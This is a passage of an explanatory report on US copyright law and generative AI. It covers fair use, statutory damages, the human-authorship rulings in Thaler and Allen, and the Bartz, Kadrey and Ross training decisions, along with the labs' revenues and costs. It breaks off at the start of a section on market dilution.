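# Copyright rulings on AI outputs and training data, and what they change for frontier AI labs

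## Copyright and how AI labs earn money

Copyright gives the author of a book, song, photograph or computer program control over who may copy it. Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, has opened two disputes about copyright. The first is whether a model's output can be copyrighted. In the United States, material that a model produces without enough human authorship has no copyright. The second is whether a company may train a model on copyrighted works without paying, and US courts disagree on this. Both disputes matter to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The answers affect what a lab can charge, what it has to pay, how many competitors it faces and perhaps how much it spends on preventing harm from its models.

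### What copyright protects

Copyright arises automatically once someone writes down, records or otherwise fixes an original work. It protects expression but not ideas, facts or methods. Anyone may read a history of the First World War and write another from the same facts, but copying its paragraphs is infringement. This distinction matters for AI because the text used to train models is very often copyrighted, but much of what they learn from it, such as grammar, dates and the general style of a detective story, is not protected.

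A copyright owner has several exclusive rights, including the rights to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly display the work. The first owner is the author, meaning the person who created the expression, or the employer if an employee created it on the job. US law requires the author to be human. Protection usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, so almost everything people have written on the web is still under copyright, whether or not they sought protection.

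A licence is the owner's permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid, normally for a fee and within limits. For example, a newspaper might let a lab train on its archive for three years but not let the lab's chatbot display the articles. The licensing market is the buying and selling of these permissions.

Some copying needs no licence. Fair use is a defence that a US court can accept from someone who copied without permission, and the four factors a judge must consider, from the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights*, are these:

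1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education.
2. The nature of the copied work. Courts tend to protect a novel more strongly than a technical manual.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was to the whole.
4. What the use does to the work's value or its potential market.

Congress deliberately gave the factors no fixed weights. According to the official notes in the U.S. Code (2008), the situations that can arise are too varied for exact rules, and a commercial purpose is weighed but does not decide the outcome. Under the first factor, judges also ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character. The factors conflict when applied to AI training. Labs copy whole works and do it for money, which weighs against them, but they can argue that teaching a model to predict text is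 a very different purpose from giving someone a book to read. The effect on authors' markets is the most disputed factor.

If the defence works for a given act of copying, the lab owes the author nothing. Otherwise, the lab needs a licence or faces damages, which can be large.

A copyright owner who wins can ask for their actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the copying, or choose statutory damages, which are set per infringed work within limits fixed by law and require no proof of loss. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, written for judges in the western states, where many AI companies are based, gives the ordinary range as $750 to $30,000 per work. The award can be as low as $200 for an innocent infringer and as high as $150,000 for a wilful one. The parties have a right to have a jury decide the amount. Legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland called the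 United States an outlier for letting plaintiffs choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment, and complained that the law gives little guidance on where in the range an award should fall.

Statutory damages are awarded per work, however many copies the infringer made, and under the U.S. Code (2024) all the parts of a compilation count as one work. The totals can still be large at the scale of AI training. For 100,000 infringed books, the minimum would be $75 million, the ordinary maximum $3 billion and the maximum for wilful infringement $15 billion. The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, which makes it hard for a lab or its investors to estimate the financial risk.

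A registration requirement limits AI labs' exposure to statutory damages. The owner of a published work can generally claim them only if the work was registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication, according to a summary of a dispute over copied website code on Internet Library, a site of case summaries. A novelist with an efficient publisher will usually qualify, but someone who has posted recipes on a blog for ten years without registering them would have to prove an actual loss, which may be only pennies.

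### How a model uses copied works

A lab begins by collecting text. Automated programs download web pages, and staff add books, code, articles and other material the lab has bought or found. Each download makes a copy. Engineers then make further copies when they remove junk and duplicates and split the text into tokens, which are fragments of a few letters each that the computer stores as numbers.

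During training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the huge set of numbers that make it up, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards, staff train the model further on sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, until it follows instructions reliably enough to sell.

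Training produces a file of parameters. The file is not an archive of books in the ordinary sense, but models can reproduce some passages nearly word for word, especially ones that appeared often in the training text.

Producing an output is separate from training. After a user types a request, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. The model does not look anything up in its training data, although some products search the web and add current articles to the request.

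Copyright law raises two separate questions for AI labs, which are whether a lab needed permission to copy the works it trained on and whether anyone owns the text or image a user receives. A country can answer them independently. For example, it could let labs train for free but deny copyright in outputs. An output that closely reproduces an existing novel can also infringe the novelist's copyright, but that leaves open whether anyone holds rights in the output itself. The training question mostly affects a lab's costs, and the output question mostly affects its revenue.

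The labs treat the law on AI training as unsettled. For example, when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it told investors that courts had not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright applies to modern AI training (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

### What the labs sell

The labs have five main sources of revenue, and they overlap.

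Subscriptions are the most familiar way AI labs earn money. Anthropic charges $20 a month for its basic paid plan and $100 or $200 for heavier use, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

Developers connect their own software to a lab's model and pay per token, at a higher rate for the text they receive than for the text they send. Sacra lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words.

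Enterprise contracts combine the two, charging a fee for each employee plus a charge for usage. They bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Just under 12,000 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74% of it in the twelve months to September 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic.

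Advertising is a newer and much smaller source of revenue. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that the business was on course for $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, mostly add to revenue from usage charges. An agent fixing a software bug may call the model dozens of times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests, so a customer can spend far more without hiring anyone. This helps explain why usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%.

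In all of these lines of business, the customer or advertiser pays for a service, not a royalty on the text or pictures the models produce. This makes a lab different from a publisher or film studio, whose income depends directly on owning the work.

### What they spend, and what they lose

Computing power is by far the largest cost. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, by Sacra's figures. It has also signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this falls in the next twelve months. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are similar. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according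 to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of press reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Staff costs come next, and part of staff pay is in shares. Labs also buy or license text, pay people to write and grade examples, and pay lawyers when copyright owners sue. The press accounts of the two companies' results include no separate figure for these data costs.

The latest quarterly results, for July to September 2026, look like this:

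| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |

"Adjusted" figures leave out certain expenses. OpenAI's omits $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which accounts for the gap between its two losses, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Anthropic's omits share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. In its filing, quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operating loss on that charge and on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice.

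Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but about $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash accounting expense. The company had borrowed through notes that lenders can turn into shares, and as the shares became more valuable it had to record the increase as an expense. Its revenue is also hard to compare with OpenAI's because the two companies count some partner sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a selling cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* described this practice in June 2026. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference widens the revenue gap between the two companies but doesn't affect their losses, because the partner's cut is subtracted either way.

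OpenAI's revenue growth has since stalled. Its annualised revenue, projected from current subscriptions and recent usage, was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic went public that month and raised $81 billion. Investors are still paying a good part of the industry's bills, so a lab's quarterly profit is a poor guide to how much it can spend.

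### Appropriability

Economists call the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps its appropriability. A firm with a patented drug can block copies for years, while a chef who invents a dish may see the restaurant next door serving it within a week. The rest of the value goes to imitators who copy the product, customers who pay less than it is worth to them, or suppliers who raise their prices because they know the innovator needs them. AI labs lose some value to all three groups. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and that money stayed with its customers.

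An AI lab would like copyright to be strong for its outputs and weak for its training data. If outputs have no copyright, the lab or its customer has one fewer tool against imitators. If training needs no licence, authors have no claim to payment for the use of their work, and the lab keeps what it would have paid them. Scholars who study how firms profit from innovation note that legal rights are only one way to protect those profits, and often a minor one.

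### From a legal rule to safety spending

Any effect a copyright ruling has on AI safety comes indirectly, through money and competition. The ruling changes a price or a cost, which affects labs' profits and how many firms can keep competing. Profit and competition then influence how much the labs devote to preventing harm. Safety spending here includes staff, computing power and delay as well as cash. Delay counts because a lab that holds a model back for a month of testing gives up a month of sales.

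If courts decided that training requires a licence, labs would buy licences and their costs would rise. A company with Anthropic's cash might hardly notice, while a start-up might give up on training its own model, leaving fewer competitors. The effect on safety is unclear, because lower profits might reduce safety budgets, while less competition might leave more time for safety work. The rule on outputs could reduce what some customers pay. An advertising agency that cannot stop others from reusing its AI-made campaign may pay less for the tool that made it, depending on how much it valued exclusivity. A company that uses a model to answer customers' emails probably never cared about exclusivity.

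Each step between a copyright ruling and a change in a lab's safety team can fail. The ruling may change costs too little to matter next to what the lab spends on compute. Contracts or secrecy may protect what copyright does not. A lab with billions from investors can absorb a loss without cutting its safety team, and a very profitable lab can choose not to expand its team.

Competition may also affect labs' decisions for reasons other than money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that it will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry does too. If that reading is right, the number of competitors could affect how much delay a lab will accept, even when its profits are healthy.

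## Who owns what an AI model produces

In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in a picture that a machine made by itself. The law is much less clear about pictures, articles and programs that a person and a model made together, which make up most of what the labs' customers produce.

### A machine cannot be the author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. In May 2019 he asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture the system had made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the machine as the author and himself only as the owner.

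The Copyright Office refused to register Thaler's picture because no human being had created it, and refused again both times he asked it to reconsider. Thaler agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship but argued that requiring it had no basis in the statute or the Constitution. He also argued that because a company can count as the author of what its employees make, he should own what his machine made. The Office replied that he had no contract with the machine. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023.

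The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Thaler on 18 March 2025, holding that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, inferred the meaning from the Act's other provisions. The length of copyright depends on when the author dies, certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, a transfer needs the owner's signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. These provisions make no sense for a machine, and the Act treats machines as tools where it mentions them. Millett relied on the Act as a whole rather than on any single provision. The ability to own property, for example, could not be the test of authorship, because married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights. She also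 relied on the fact that the Copyright Office had required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act.

The employment argument also failed. Under the Act, an employer is "considered the author" of an employee's work, which moves a human creator's rights to the employer, but here there were no rights to move.

The judges did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, so their ruling does not stop Congress from changing the rule. They also did not decide whether building and using the machine could make Thaler the author, because he had not raised that argument before the Office. Millett wrote that people can hold copyright in work they make with AI's help. The judges did not have to decide how much help is too much, because Thaler claimed to have contributed nothing.

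On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). People on both sides of the debate had asked the justices to clarify the rule, according to IPWatchdog (*Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). The refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's decision in place but is not a ruling on who was right, so the decision does not bind other appeals courts. The Seventh Circuit, however, had already held in a case about a wildflower garden that authors must be human.

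Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomed the decision but expected it to have little practical effect. That seems right, because most people who use a model to make something will name themselves as the author on the copyright application, and the dispute will then be about what they contributed.

### How much a person must add

The U.S. Copyright Office addressed whether AI outputs can be copyrighted in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). It had received more than 10,000 comments on AI, about half of them on outputs. The great majority of commenters on outputs agreed that material made wholly by AI has no copyright, but they disagreed about material with some human contribution. The Office concluded that Congress did not need to change the law. In its view, a person has copyright in an output only to the extent that they determined its expressive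 elements, and examiners must judge this case by case.

A prompt, the user's written request to a model, does not meet that test on its own. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the user supplies a subject and a style, which copyright does not protect, and the model picks the rhymes, words and structure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief, gives this example and compares the user to a collector who commissions a painting. The collector may give directions and reject several attempts, but the painter is still the author. Writing hundreds of prompts doesn't help either, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone earns no copyright.

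The Office limited this conclusion to "current generally available technology" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, 2025). If users gain finer control over what a model produces, the conclusion could change without any change in the law.

An artist who feeds their own drawing into a model keeps copyright in whatever remains visible of it in the output. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025) describes the registration of a hand-drawn illustration that an AI system had made look realistic. The Copyright Office registered the drawing but excluded what the AI had added, including the three-dimensional nose and lips and the shadows in the background. Someone who edits an output heavily enough has copyright in the edits, and someone who creatively chooses and arranges several outputs has copyright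 in the arrangement.

An applicant to the U.S. Copyright Office must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the copyright claim. Registrations of works containing AI material have become routine. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, told a Senate subcommittee that it had registered hundreds of these works by January 2025 and more than 7,000 by May 2026 (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026).

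### Zarya of the Dawn

Kris Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with Midjourney, an AI image generator. The US Copyright Office registered the comic in 2022, then reopened the file after learning how Kashtanova had made the pictures. In February 2023 it allowed copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not in the pictures themselves (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Kashtanova had retouched some of the images, but the Office found the changes to one character's mouth too slight to qualify for copyright.

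A publisher who reprinted the whole comic would infringe by copying its words and layout, but a shop that printed one of the pictures on a T-shirt without the text would not. This may be tolerable for a novelist who uses AI illustrations. It's a bigger problem for a company that mainly wants to own an image, such as a mascot, unless a person draws or substantially reworks it.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

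The courts have yet to decide whether the Office is right about prompts. The main test is a lawsuit by Jason Allen, whose picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a state art competition in 2022. Allen said he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four images each time. He picked one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. His copyright application didn't mention AI, but press coverage of his prize did.

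The Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he gave up the claim to the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, and in September 2024 he sued Shira Perlmutter, as head of the Office, in federal court in Colorado.

Allen argues that the picture reflects his creative decisions and that chance has never ruled out copyright, since a photographer may own the rights to a lucky shot. He relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a studio portrait. The Office replies that the photographer in that case had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and the light. Allen does not claim to have specified how many people would appear in his picture, what they would wear or where the light would fall. The government also points to the results another Midjourney user got after asking for a happy white bunny with low ears. The four bunnies differed from one another,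 and one looked unhappy, several had their ears up and one was missing an ear.

On these facts the Office has the better argument. Allen's hundreds of attempts suggest that he was mainly searching for a picture he liked rather than shaping one. He has also refused to disclose his prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick, and his refusal makes his case harder to prove.

A win for the U.S. Copyright Office might not settle much. In a footnote, the Office told the judge that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let people edit an image by describing the changes they want. A user can tell one of these models to turn a coat green and leave everything else alone, which is more control than Allen had. The judge could also rule only that the Office may insist on the disclosure Allen refused to make, without deciding whether prompts can make someone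 an author.

Allen filed his last brief on 27 February 2026, according to Artificial Inventor, the website of the team behind Thaler's case. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision by the end of September. In mid-October, *AI and Copyright* (Williamson, 2026) still described the Office's position as under challenge in court. Kip Currier (2026) noted in May that another artist, Ankit Sahni, has sued through his company over an image that combines his own photograph with Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

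### Code that a model writes

Copyright protects the text of a computer program but not what the program does. It therefore matters who wrote the text, and AI models are writing a growing amount of software.

The closest precedent is *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a 1989 Ninth Circuit case. A woman had told a team of programmers what tasks a payroll company's software should perform and how it should sort the data. She had written none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. A developer who asks a coding agent for a page where customers can change their delivery dates is in much the same position.

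A developer who gives detailed enough directions might have a stronger claim to authorship. In 1991 the Third Circuit held that a man who had closely directed a printer's work on a composite map could be its author, because the printer had changed nothing of substance. By analogy, someone who writes out a routine line by line and has a model translate it into Python may be the author of the result. But much of what they specify will be a method, which copyright doesn't protect.

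Most AI-assisted programming falls between these cases. A developer asks for a feature, rejects the first version, rewrites some of the second and decides how the files fit together. If the courts follow the Office's approach to *Zarya*, the developer's employer would own the rewritten parts and perhaps the overall arrangement, but not the functions the model wrote. A rival who copied the entire program would probably infringe, but one who copied a single AI-written module might not. The claim to the arrangement is weaker for software than for a comic, because efficiency often dictates how a program is organised and courts do not protect choices made for efficiency.

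Employment contracts do not give a company copyright in AI-written material, since an employer can take over only the rights that its employee had. A US company generally has to register a work before it can sue over copying, and the application must identify the AI-generated material. Few teams will be able to say, two years later, which lines a person wrote. A company that knowingly claims the AI-written parts as its own risks losing the registration. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a 2023 case, which was not about AI, in which a claimant lost a registration for knowingly failing to exclude material that someone else had created.

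The labs face the same problem to the extent that their own engineers use models to write code. They can rely on trade secrecy, which protects valuable information that a business keeps confidential, whoever or whatever wrote it. A lab that runs its training software only on its own machines therefore loses little if the code has no copyright. An app that customers install is more exposed, because people can examine and copy it. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes, but that condition depends on copyright, so anyone can ignore it where nobody owns the code.

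### Model weights

Weights is another name for a model's parameters. Whether anyone can own copyright in a file of them is doubtful.

The argument against copyright in a model's weights is that no person chose them. Engineers pick the data, the model's design and the training method, and then a program adjusts the weights automatically. The Office's rules, as Millett quotes them, exclude works that a "mere mechanical process" produces without creative input from a human author.

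A lab would answer that its engineers contribute a great deal of creativity. It could compare the weights to a compilation, such as an anthology, whose editor has copyright in the selection. Or it could call them a computer program, which the Act defines as instructions that bring about a certain result in a computer. The compilation argument is weak because nobody can see the selection of training data by reading the weights, the way a reader can see an editor's selection in an anthology. The program argument is better, but a program also needs a human author. The engineers' choices affect how well the model performs without determining any particular weight, much as Allen's prompts influenced his picture without fixing its details.

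The answer matters little for a lab that keeps its weights secret. If someone steals the weights, the lab can rely on trade secret and computer crime law. Distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a lab's outputs, does not involve copying the weights.

The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have more to lose. Some attach conditions to the download, such as limits on commercial use. A company that got the model from someone else and never agreed to the conditions could argue that, without copyright, it needs no permission to use it.

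### Britain and China

Other countries have answered the question differently. A British law of 1988 allows copyright in a work that a computer generates without a human author, and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author. Protection lasts fifty years from the year the work was made.

The law does not specify whether that person is the user who typed the prompt or the company that built the model. In *Nova v. Mazooma*, a 2006 case about a pool video game, an English judge treated the programmer as the author of the images on the screen and gave the player no share. A lab could cite that case to claim copyright in its users' outputs, although a prompt usually contributes more to the result than a player's shot does. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on the rule and leaned towards repealing it unless evidence emerged that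 it was useful. Repeal would need an Act of Parliament.

Some Chinese courts require much less human input for copyright than the US Copyright Office does. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man named Li, who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman. A blogger had published it without permission. The judges found that Li had made personal, aesthetic choices when he wrote the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted the results, and they treated the model as his tool. They rejected the idea that the model's designers were the authors, because the designers had not intended to make that picture. Li won 500 yuan, about $70.

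Chinese courts do not protect every AI image. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney images of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer could not show enough original choices behind them. Both this court and the one that ruled for Li looked closely at what the user did, as the US Copyright Office does, but unlike the Office they count the choices that go into prompts as authorship. The Office would probably have found that Li supplied only ideas.

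## Whether labs may train on copyrighted works without permission

Three US rulings have shaped the answer most so far. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco, ruling two days apart, held that Anthropic's and Meta's training of language models on books was fair use, but they disagreed about why. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. All three were summary judgments, which judges grant without a trial when there is no genuine dispute over the important facts. The outcomes depended on where the copies came from, what the finished product was for and how well the copyright owners could prove harm.

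### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It put both sets of files into a permanent digital library, from which engineers picked books for training.

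Judge William Alsup treated the training, the scanning and the pirated library as three separate uses and applied the four fair use factors to each. He found the training transformative, "spectacularly so". Claude was not giving users the authors' books, and the authors did not allege that it had ever reproduced their text for anyone. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if they had.

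The authors also argued that Claude would lead to an explosion of books competing with theirs. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He also rejected their claim to lost licence fees, saying the law gives authors no right to a market in training licences.

The scanning was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each printed book and replaced it with one digital file, which it did not share outside the company. The pirated library was not fair use, because Anthropic had kept the files indefinitely, including ones it had decided not to train on, and each had taken the place of a copy it could have bought. Buying the same book afterwards did not undo the infringement. Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained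 on the file and deleted it at once.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion before trial, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning. If other judges adopt it, a lab will need a lawful copy of each book but no licence. A second-hand copy may cost a few dollars, none of which goes to the author. In August 2026 Axios reported a call for the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI companies for destroying books.

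### Kadrey v. Meta

The novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and eleven other authors sued Meta over Llama, its family of open-weight models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, then dropped the idea and downloaded pirated copies.

Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative. He disagreed about the pirated files, because he judged the download by its purpose. Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama, so whether the download was fair use depended on whether the training was.

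Their bigger disagreement was over the fourth factor, harm to the market, which Chhabria considered the most important. He described three ways the authors might have proved it. They might have shown that Llama could reproduce their books, but Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than fifty words from any of them. They might have relied on lost licence fees, which Chhabria, like Alsup, ruled out. Or they might have relied on market dilution, the theory that training harms authors by flooding their market with competing works that do not copy them.

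Chhabria thought the third argument could well have won, but the authors had barely raised it and offered no evidence for it, while Meta had produced an analysis finding that Llama's release had not affected their sales. He therefore ruled for Meta. The decision bound only the thirteen authors, and he wrote that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He expected that in many circumstances a company that trained on copyrighted books without paying would be breaking the law.

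He also criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. A child who learns to write well may one day produce a few books, but a model lets one person generate an endless number of them with little effort. Chhabria expected readers to go on buying Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson, but he thought less celebrated biographies of Johnson might lose sales to machine-written ones, and that fewer people would then write biographies.

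Both decisions were wins for the labs on the facts before the courts, but Chhabria more or less told the next authors who sue what evidence to bring.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search. The court decisions in it are public, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a decision. Each one links to the passage it summarises.

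Ross wanted to build a tool that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million court decisions. To train it, Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages, which the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passages they graded as "great" were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. In effect, Ross's program learned to match questions to answers from pairs that Westlaw's editors had already made.

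The trial judge was Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in a Delaware district court. In 2023 he left most of the case for a jury. He changed his mind in his February 2025 *Memorandum Opinion*, finding that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld Bibas's ruling. This was the first US appeals court decision on whether AI training could be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

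Copyright protected the headnotes because their editors chose which legal point to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase them. The court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would be protected. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to a sentence when there are only a few ways to express its idea. There may be few accurate ways to summarise a rule of law in a line or two.

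On fair use, Ross argued that it never showed the headnotes to customers and used them only in training. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). But Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a product for the same purpose, so she considered Ross's use minimally transformative at best.

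*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), by the business consultant Markus Brinsa, covers the other factors. The second slightly favoured Ross because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. On the third, Ross pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help because each headnote was a complete work and Ross could have written its questions from the public decisions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

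#### Substitution or licensing markets?

Some coverage gave a different reason for the result. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit ruled that training is not fair use when a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. If that were the holding, it would threaten every frontier lab, because publishers now regularly sell such licences.

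The accounts that explain the decision by market substitution are right. Near the start of her opinion, Montgomery-Reeves based the decision on Ross's hope of becoming a "direct competitor" and its use of the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose". Ross had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the June hearing on whether Ross had built a market substitute.

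The licensing explanation probably comes from the earlier ruling. Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for AI training data as well as harm to Westlaw itself, as the law professor Matthew Sag reported in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), and Thomson Reuters repeated the argument on appeal. How lawyers have since used the Third Circuit's decision suggests that the court did not adopt it. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a lobby group for copyright owners, would gain a great deal from an appeals court ruling that lost training licences defeat fair use, but its October brief in the lawsuits against OpenAI cites *Ross* only on transformative purpose, not in its argument that licensing markets count.

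The court also noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI" and could only return passages that judges had already written. That makes *Ross* an awkward but still relevant precedent for ChatGPT. Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the ruling to hurt the labs, and lawyers who spoke to Law360 expected other courts to test its reasoning almost immediately.

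The court's focus on the finished product is the part of the ruling most likely to matter in other cases. A newspaper can argue that it informs people about the news and that a chatbot trained on its articles does the same. A lab can reply that its model also writes code, translates letters and drafts contracts, whereas Ross's program did only Westlaw's job. Labs also have a stronger argument than Ross that copying was necessary, because Ross had ten million free court decisions to work from, while nobody has an uncopyrighted supply of modern prose on the scale that frontier models use.

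### Whether lost licence fees count

The misreading of *Ross* touches a real dispute over whether lost licence fees should count against fair use. When a lab trains on a work without paying, the copyright owner can lose the fee the lab would otherwise have had to pay. But the same is true of every fair use, such as a critic quoting a novel without paying the novelist. If courts always counted this loss, fair use would never succeed, but if they never counted it, they would ignore even the loss of a thriving licensing business.

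Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees from training licences as market harm. Judges in New York have been more receptive to claims of lost licence fees. In 1994 the Second Circuit, the appeals court there, ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had set up a workable system for selling permission to copy. The court counted lost fees in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The Copyright Alliance argues that the market for training licences now meets that test, and lists deals that OpenAI, Amazon, Stability AI and others have made with news organisations and music companies.

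In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag replies that owners cannot control the market for a transformative use. He adds that many of these deals buy access to material or avoid a lawsuit, so they do not prove that a general market for training rights exists. He also argues that nobody could license text at the scale of the internet. The point about access seems right for contracts that give a lab a publisher's private archive or let a chatbot display today's articles. It is weaker for deals whose main purpose is training, and each new deal of that kind helps the publishers' case.

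### The argument over market dilution

Market dilution matters more to the labs than lost licence fees, because an author could prove it without showing that a model reproduced even one sentence of their work.

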